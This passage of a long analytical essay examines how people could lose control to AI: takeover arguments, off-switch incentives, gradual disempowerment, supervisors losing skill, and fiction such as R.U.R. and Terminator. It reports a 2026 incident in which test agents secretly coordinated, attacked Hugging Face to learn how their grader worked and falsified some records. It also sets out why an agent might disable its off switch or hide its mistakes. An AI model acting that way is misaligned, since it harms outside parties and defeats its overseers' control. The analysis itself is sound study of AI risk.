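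LeCun has since said the same of machines more capable than people. In The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he argues that a company's smartest employee does not automatically become its boss. Entrepreneur quotes him predicting that people will have a staff of superintelligent AI systems and "we're going to be their boss". He does not seem to expect such systems soon. At a summit in India in 2026, he questioned claims that superintelligence was imminent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

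These arguments are most persuasive in combination. A sudden takeover would require a system capable of it, a reason for the system to attempt it, and people who fail to stop it. If each of these conditions had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of a takeover would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But they may not be independent. Suppose a system capable of taking control has a 50% chance of having a reason to try, and people have a 50% chance of failing to stop it if it tries. The chance of a takeover is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. These figures are invented, but they show why much of the disagreement is about whether ability makes the other two conditions more likely.

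### Reasons to resist the off switch

A system could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it never evolved a survival instinct. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.90 points. If it could disable the switch by giving up 0.02 points, its expected score would rise to 0.98. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though it gets points only for finishing the task.

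The agent's designers could and should deduct more than 0.08 points for touching the switch. But that penalty covers only the behavior they anticipated. The agent might instead hide its mistakes so that nobody has a reason to use the switch.

Pinker considers such scenarios self-refuting. He says they assume that engineers are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that the machine is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He is probably right that such a capable machine would understand its instructions, but it could still pursue something else, as his own distinction between intelligence and goals implies.

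In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that people who propose simply switching off a superintelligent machine assume it is too stupid to foresee this. His objection applies to machines that can outthink people. With a weaker system, it matters more whether people notice the danger in time and are willing to do without the system.

Suppose a firm's AI system causes losses of $10,000 a day, but the firm would lose $50,000 a day without it. The managers do best to leave it on, even though they know about the losses and could switch it off. Switching it off becomes more expensive as the employees who used to do the work leave or forget how. The managers still make the decision, so the system does not dominate them. But if a country's banks, hospitals and power grid came to depend on AI in the same way, people would have little real control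 even if they could still switch it off.

### Control without greater intelligence

LeCun's comparison with a boss can also count against the objection. If bosses can direct people smarter than themselves, then superior intelligence is not what puts someone in charge, and lacking it need not keep an AI system from taking charge. Bosses have power because they control money, access and jobs, and because other people carry out their decisions. A scheduling program that can cut drivers' hours has some power over them, even if it understands little about their lives.

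Pinker argues that an AI would be a "brain in a vat" without human cooperation, but people are already cooperating. OpenClaw users gave an agent access to their files, and one user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent.

Large numbers can also make up for low ability. Suppose an expert succeeds at a difficult task half the time, while an AI agent succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. If 1,000 copies each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real chance could be much lower. Repeated attempts also help only when failures do little damage to whoever makes them, as when a burglar tries many doors to find one that is unlocked.

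Speed has a similar effect. An agent that makes mediocre decisions in seconds can make hundreds before a person has reviewed the first few, and some may be hard to undo.

People can also be right that a system is inferior overall but wrong about the skills that matter. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, as Pinker believes, a system can be far better than people at one task and hopeless at another. ChatGPT 3.5 beat people on a school mathematics test but did worse on the problems they found easy. How dangerous a system is depends on which skills it has and what people connect it to, and an average over all its abilities is a poor guide to either.

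Such judgements can also go out of date. In 2018, Pinker wrote that AI programs had little ability to handle problems they were not set up to solve, and that none had "made a move toward taking over the lab". He also knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also reports that agents the company was testing gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. The agents were not trying to run the company, but anyone who still relied on Pinker's observation would have been unprepared for them. His distinction between intelligence and motivation has held up better because it does not depend on what AI could do in 2018.

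### How people could lose control gradually

AI might be able to dominate without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control through many ordinary decisions, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

They first give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the institutions need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their labour.

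Replacing some of that labour with AI can make sense for each firm. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and avoid the payroll taxes and minimum wages due on human workers. Competitors then have a reason to do the same. The AI does not have to be better than the people it replaces. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI-made stories, songs and pictures have spread because they are cheap and easy to personalise, even though they cannot always match the best human work. Under the earlier cost formula, too, an AI that made twice as many errors was often the better choice.

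As machines do more of the work, firms and students who expect them to take over a job invest less in training for it, which makes the machines harder to do without. People could still become richer during this stage. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise from 60 units to 100, but workers' smaller share of income gives them much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

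Institutions then lose a practical reason to look after people. Suppose workers provide 80% of a government's tax revenue. A policy that makes them 10% less productive reduces that revenue by 8%. If AI companies provide most of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same policy reduces it by 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what governments can do. Automated forces could remove that limit.

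Trying to fix one part of the problem may make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty but makes citizens more dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence the laws and public attitudes that might restrain them.

This process could begin with AI that people rightly consider inferior, but such AI probably could not complete it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every role. If AI stayed bad at something essential, comparative advantage would keep people's work valuable and leave them some bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

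Institutions may also keep serving people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still run the elections, courts and police in these countries, so neither example shows what happens when a state can do without people altogether. They acknowledge that nobody has ever seen such a society. The lack of examples makes their prediction hard to refute, but it also means the crucial step in their argument rests on analogy.

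### Supervisors who lose the skill to supervise

One part of this process can already happen between one person and one agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, because users practise the task less and lose track of what the agent is doing. This goes further than the finding that people overrate their supervision, because it implies that even a good supervisor may become worse.

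The idea builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had this problem.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the next version on them, the agent can learn to produce plans that discourage close reading, even if nobody intends this. Supervisors then find even less to question, and their approvals become an even less reliable sign of good work.

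*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It draws on research on older automation and chatbots, and on early studies and personal accounts of programming agents. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a potential one. In the coding study described earlier, people got better at fixing hidden defects between the first and second rounds, but the rounds covered only a few short tasks, and the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe would take much longer to appear.

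They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine get documents to judge, whereas people using an agent must authorise actions while following a long plan in real time. They also suggest remedies, such as having people regularly do the task without AI and planting known errors to check whether supervisors notice them. If these work, the decline is avoidable. Even if they don't, someone who approves everything has lost control of only one agent, and their employer can still take away its access.

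### Whether slow adoption would keep people in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly and stay in control of it. In 2018, Pinker had also compared AI to other technologies, writing that engineers develop them all bit by bit, test them before using them and keep adjusting them.

If adoption is slow, people have more time to discover failures and write rules. An organisation can also keep employees who know how to do the work, so that switching the system off remains practical. Public opinion may help slow adoption, since few people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make important decisions on its own.

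But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about slow change, so slowness alone does not answer it. Suppose an organisation hands AI 3% of its remaining human decisions each year. Few people would notice each year's change, yet after 23 years humans would make fewer than half of the decisions. A slow process gives people more chances to stop it, but this helps only if they use them.

The speed of adoption also varies. A hospital may spend years testing a diagnostic system, while a person can connect an agent to their inbox in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulators to fall behind, and firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a competitive disadvantage. The outcome may depend less on the average speed of adoption than on whether people can still reverse it in the most important sectors, such as banking and defence.

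A law requiring a human to make the final decision would not settle this either, because that decision may be a formality if the official has no time to examine the AI's recommendation or no longer understands the subject. Researchers could test this by comparing how often officials overrule good and bad recommendations. Officials who overrule both equally often are not exercising much control.

### The Hugging Face incident

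In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

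These 700 agents were a majority of those that communicated, but at most 3.5% of the 20,000 or more that OpenAI launched. The others may never have had the opportunity to take part. Among 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they tried to fool the program that scored their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked, assuming it would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. The agents could break into a company's systems, yet they spent days acting on a mistaken assumption about their own test, which shows how uneven an AI system's abilities can be.

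Neither report describes agents that wanted to rule anyone, which is consistent with Pinker's point about motivation. But the agents still did harm, and a failure to understand their instructions does not explain it. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others. Some refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action until another agent told it to go ahead.

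METR also thinks the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But the group was far from perfectly organised, and agents sometimes got in each other's way.

Oversight failed for a time and then worked. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity.

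OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It says the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in this kind of test. It also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both claims reflect well on its products and plans, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. METR's own investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on the questions. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. The investigators add that they may have missed some of what happened because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those records, apparently as tests.

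The incident is only partly a case of knowingly accepting risk from an AI regarded as inferior. OpenAI knew of some risk, since it had tried to isolate the agents, but neither report records whether its staff thought the agents were less capable than themselves. Hugging Face, which was exposed to the attack, had not agreed to the test.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss of control possible. The attack shows that AI agents can seriously harm an outside company without anyone telling them to. The agents had access for days and lost it when people intervened, so the attack does not show AI dominance. The decision to stop them was also relatively easy, since no hospital or bank relied on these tests.

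AI systems might become dominant gradually, without anything that looks much like an attack. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. An organisation could also switch off its AI systems for a day, after making sure that nobody would get hurt, and see how much of its work people could still do.

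## How popular writing presents AI as a threat

Long before anyone built an AI system, writers told two different stories about machines taking control. In one, a superior machine seizes power. In the other, people gradually become unable to do without the machines that serve them.

A writer's choice of story frames the threat from AI, making some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. In a story about a machine that seizes power, the cause is the machine and the obvious remedy is not to build it, while a story about dependence traces the danger to people's own choices and suggests handing over less. A writer who tells a story about dependence also has to explain why people would let a machine gain so much influence, since the machine doesn't take it without their permission.

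### Servants that people cannot do without

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, described people's growing dependence on machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Charles Darwin had published his theory of natural selection four years earlier, and Butler argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. In his account, people keep and improve the machines that serve them well, so machines become more powerful and self-regulating even though nobody is trying to make them dominant.

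Butler expected people to become the inferior race, but he thought machines would look after them as people look after horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed, repair and build them. He did not expect people to escape by refusing this work, because more of them spent their lives tending machines every day. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

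He may not have meant this seriously, and his test isn't enough to show that people have lost control. Most people would go hungry without ploughs, but they haven't lost control to ploughs, because a plough doesn't decide anything.

Butler's letter still explains much of why people accept machines they think inferior. Someone can be right that each machine is less capable than they are and saves them trouble, and yet help to build up something they cannot get rid of. But Butler was warning readers who were proud of their machines and apparently saw no danger in them, so his letter doesn't explain why people would accept the risk knowingly.

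In his later novel *Erewhon*, Butler quotes a fictional author who argues that machines having little consciousness now is "no security" against their developing more, since a mollusc does not have much either. The comparison shows that an inferior machine could have superior successors, but not that it will, since most molluscs still have little consciousness after hundreds of millions of years.

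In April 2000, the magazine Wired published another version of the story, *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage.

Kaczynski begins by assuming that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. People then let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Society becomes more complex, until nobody understands the decisions that keep it running. At that point, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In this account, machines gain power without trying to take it and without people choosing to hand it over.

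Kaczynski also considers a scenario in which people keep control of the machines and the danger comes from a small elite. He expects this elite to run the large systems, while everyone else controls only things like their own car or computer. Since the elite would no longer need other people's work, it could kill them, reduce the birth rate or keep them as contented as domestic animals.

Kaczynski's passage explains how people could become dependent on machines that are better than them at everything, but not why they would rely on machines they regard as inferior. Under the earlier formula, people also hand over work to a machine that does it worse if it saves them enough time. They could become just as dependent on such machines, and the decisions would be worse than their own.

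Joy himself worried most about technologies that can copy themselves, such as robots and engineered organisms, because one mistake could multiply. He thought so few people were alarmed partly because they quickly get used to new technology and accept it without question. When he asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about people merging with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy did not find this reassuring. In stories where people lose control by becoming dependent on technology, they do so by getting used to each change.

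### Machines that seize power

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1923), made the word "robot" famous. In it, artificial workers revolt and kill everyone on Earth except one man. Much of the play is about why people made so many Robots. A Robot does the work of two and a half people and costs three-quarters of a cent per hour. The factory's business manager, Busman, says that firms will collapse if they don't buy Robots. When American workers smash the Robots, people give the Robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then buy Robots as soldiers.

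The characters have plenty of warning. People stop having children, and universities petition to limit production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments and manufacturers order more Robots. Dr Gall, who designs them, says nobody has the courage to demand an end to production because "it's more convenient to get your work done by the Robots."

The managers knowingly accept a risk, but they don't think the Robots are less capable than people. Domin, who runs the factory, calls them enormously intelligent and mechanically more perfect than humans. He feels safe because they have no desires, and jokes that it would be easier to make nuts and bolts rebel. Steven Pinker later made a similar argument that intelligence does not bring a wish for power, although he also expected engineers to test their machines. In the play, some Robots show signs of defiance, which the managers treat as a mechanical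 fault.

Domin's wife, Helena, asks Gall to make the Robots more like people, hoping that Robots who understood people would not hate them. Gall secretly changes a few hundred. One of these, Radius, tells Helena he wants to be master over people. Gall warns her that it is dangerous to save Radius from destruction, but she does so anyway, and he goes on to lead the revolt. Helena accepts the risk out of pity, rather than to save effort or keep up with rivals.

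In *R.U.R.*, as Robots surround the house, the characters argue about what caused the revolt. Gall blames the changes he made to the Robots, which would mean they took power because they had acquired a motive. Busman points out that Gall changed only one Robot in a million, and blames the number of Robots and the customers who wanted them. In his view, people had already put themselves at the Robots' mercy, and almost anything could have started the revolt. The play is therefore partly about dependence. Čapek seems to have wanted audiences to focus on the humans. An online guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

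The *Terminator* films spend much less time on why people accept the risk. Skynet, a military computer network, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. In the second film, a character briefly explains that unmanned bombers had flown with a perfect record before the military removed people from strategic decisions. This is a good example of automation complacency, but the films are mostly about fighting robots, and someone who remembers only the fighting may see little danger in an AI agent that sorts email.

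In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a takeover as a prediction. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, and cannot read off from those numbers what a system will do.
2. Training favours systems that pursue goals, because they do better on many tests.
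3. Developers cannot choose these goals reliably, so a superintelligent system would almost certainly want something other than what people want.
4. The system would not care about people but would want resources they need to live.
5. It would win the resulting conflict, and humanity would die out.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every country must stop large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

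Huntington (2026), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a medical journal, points out that the book concerns future superintelligence, not current AI. Someone can therefore think today's chatbots are stupid and still accept every step of the book's argument. Because the argument doesn't require anyone to regard the dangerous system as inferior, it doesn't raise the puzzle of why people accept risk from AI they consider inferior. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book says that companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything. They would be exposing everyone else to the result, whether or not other people accepted the risk.

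| Text | How machines gain control | Why people let it happen | Whether people think the machines less capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Among the Machines* | People come to depend on them | Each machine is useful | Yes, to begin with |
| Čapek | Robots revolt | Cheap labour, competition and war | No, but they think Robots want nothing |
| *Terminator* films | A defence network attacks | Automated weapons had worked well | No |
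| Kaczynski, quoted by Joy | People come to depend on them | Machines make better decisions | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence defeats people | Companies build what they cannot control | No |

### What reviewers said about the 2025 book

Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly objected to gaps in its argument. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk Magazine, Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, with premises they don't fully explain and examples that don't quite make sense. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that they had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Gary Marcus, in The Times Literary Supplement, thought the situation was worrying but much less so than they suggest.

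Kraus (2025) states the uncertainty in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. As with the conditions for a takeover discussed earlier, every step of the argument has to hold. If three independent steps each had a 90% chance of holding, the argument would have about a 73% chance of being right. At 50% each, the chance would be 12.5%. Either figure would be a good reason to worry about human extinction, but neither is high enough to justify stating in a title that everyone dies.

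Another common objection is that nobody can say how an AI system would actually defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in the book by comparing superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A beginner can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison is a good reply to people who demand an exact plan, but it doesn't show that AI will become that much better than people at things other than chess, or that it will start with enough resources to win. Stockfish can lose to a strong player if it starts without its queen. People might supply AI with those resources, as some OpenClaw users have begun to do, but that claim needs a separate argument.

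*Contra Collier on IABIED*, an online reply, agrees with Collier that details matter but calls her review disappointing. Its writer preferred reviews by Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford, which disputed particular points but still addressed the main argument. This preference is reasonable when a mistake affects only an example, but a mistake in one of the five steps is more serious because the conclusion depends on all of them.

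Reviewers also disagreed about the book's style. Transformer's *Book Review* says it should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read, while the reviewer for The Times found it readable and compelling. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismisses it as "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". The tone is deliberately blunt because MIRI thinks the public is tired of polished messages and may respond to a clear warning. Other people who worry about AI prefer moderate language, to keep the trust of governments, universities and companies.

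Steven Levy wrote in Wired that the book's scenarios seemed too bizarre to be true, but that he could not be sure they were wrong.

### Whether threat stories exaggerate AI or serve its makers

Critics were already calling the danger of AI exaggerated before the book came out. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, describes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. It also cites a Washington Post article that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

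Some researchers blame fiction for giving people the wrong idea of AI. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts said that films and books distract the public from what AI can do now. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society. Another said the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe altogether. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common either view is.

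A vivid story about an AI takeover can make one seem more likely than it is, and can also make smaller dangers look harmless by comparison. An agent that deletes a company's records does far less damage than Skynet, but it may still bankrupt the company.

Threat stories may also help the companies that build AI. Saying a product could destroy the world implies it is extremely powerful, which could attract investors and engineers. Transformer describes Yudkowsky's early warnings about the power of AI as "intoxicating" as well as alarming. The Spectator says he helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, and that Sam Altman has credited him with an important role in OpenAI's history. The warnings may therefore have encouraged the development they were meant to prevent. But Yudkowsky now wants that development to stop, so their effect on the industry is poor evidence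 that he exaggerates to help it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It adds that even if the talk did increase investment, people would not necessarily ignore present harms. The paper accepts, however, that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current problems, as could anyone who talks only about future systems and plays down the harm AI is already doing.

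A speaker who gains from a warning may still be right, so the warning has to be judged on its evidence. The speaker's motives are easier to judge from what they ask for. A company gives up nothing by calling its AI dangerous and asking to regulate itself. It could lose time and money if it asks for outside evaluators and a slower pace, as Anthropic's chief executive did in September 2026, although strict rules might hurt smaller rivals more.

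The public seems less suspicious of AI leaders' warnings about existential risk than many critics are. In Politico's September poll, 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt, Landymore reports. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they worked poorly, because 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

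*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction claim. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States. No one took part in more than one experiment. The samples came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and were balanced for gender and political ideology.

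Participants in three of the groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

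The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
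|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the increase was not significant after the correction. People's ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

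One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The third experiment found a small rise instead, and its margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.2 points. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, or at least overestimated.

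Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were after reading five headlines. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms are often more concerned with how newspapers, research funders and governments use their limited space, money and time. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles about AI each month, and five of them are about human extinction. Its readers may care about biased hiring software as much as ever but read half as much about it. A survey that lets people rate both dangers highly cannot measure that drop in coverage.

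*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on institutions an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. The review also suggests that describing AI in human terms makes imagined machine minds more vivid, but says researchers still need to test how much this contributes.

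Hoes and Gilardi say that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, citing a 2023 study of UK headlines by Roe and Perkins. Coverage may have changed in the three years since, and a study of headlines cannot show what readers came to believe.

The experiments also don't show whether threat stories change how people use AI. The published ratings cover risk and benefit, but not whether participants thought AI inferior to themselves or would give it a task. The researchers also didn't compare stories in which AI seizes control with stories in which people come to depend on it. A useful experiment would give some people a story about a machine revolt and others a story about a firm whose staff slowly forget how to work without its software. Participants would then decide how much access to give a real but mediocre agent. If the revolt story leads people to see weak systems as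 harmless, its readers should give the agent more access than readers of the other story.

### Warnings and polls in September 2026

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry gave unusually stark warnings as polls showed widespread alarm. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

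On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Politico's pollsters began interviewing people the next day and found that most saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze says the talk of AI's dangers had "sparked concerns", and Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

The poll cannot show that the warnings caused the alarm. Every respondent answered after the essay appeared, and neither article gives an earlier result for the same question, so there is nothing to compare the answers with. Even an earlier poll of the same size, about 2,000 people, would have reliably detected only a change larger than roughly 3 percentage points, which is the margin of error for the difference between two such polls.

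People may also have been worried already. Six months earlier, about half the voters in the Fox News poll were very or extremely concerned that AI would take control. The attack on Hugging Face and other news about rogue agents came in between, and could have alarmed both the public and the executives. The executives may have spoken out partly because the public was worried.

The poll could have affected people's answers, because it asked about the AI leaders' warnings as well as the danger. If the question about the warnings came first, people would have been reminded of them or heard of them for the first time. Only 26% called the warnings a marketing stunt, but the others didn't necessarily believe them, since some may have had no opinion.

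To measure the influence of the warnings, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the warnings, and ask whether they had heard them. Suppose the share who see a serious risk rises from 60% to 68% among those who heard the warnings, and from 50% to 55% among those who did not. Something else must have caused the 5-point rise in the second group, so at most the extra 3 points in the first group would suggest that the warnings had an effect. Even that difference could come from other AI news, because people who heard about Amodei's essay probably heard more about rogue agents too.
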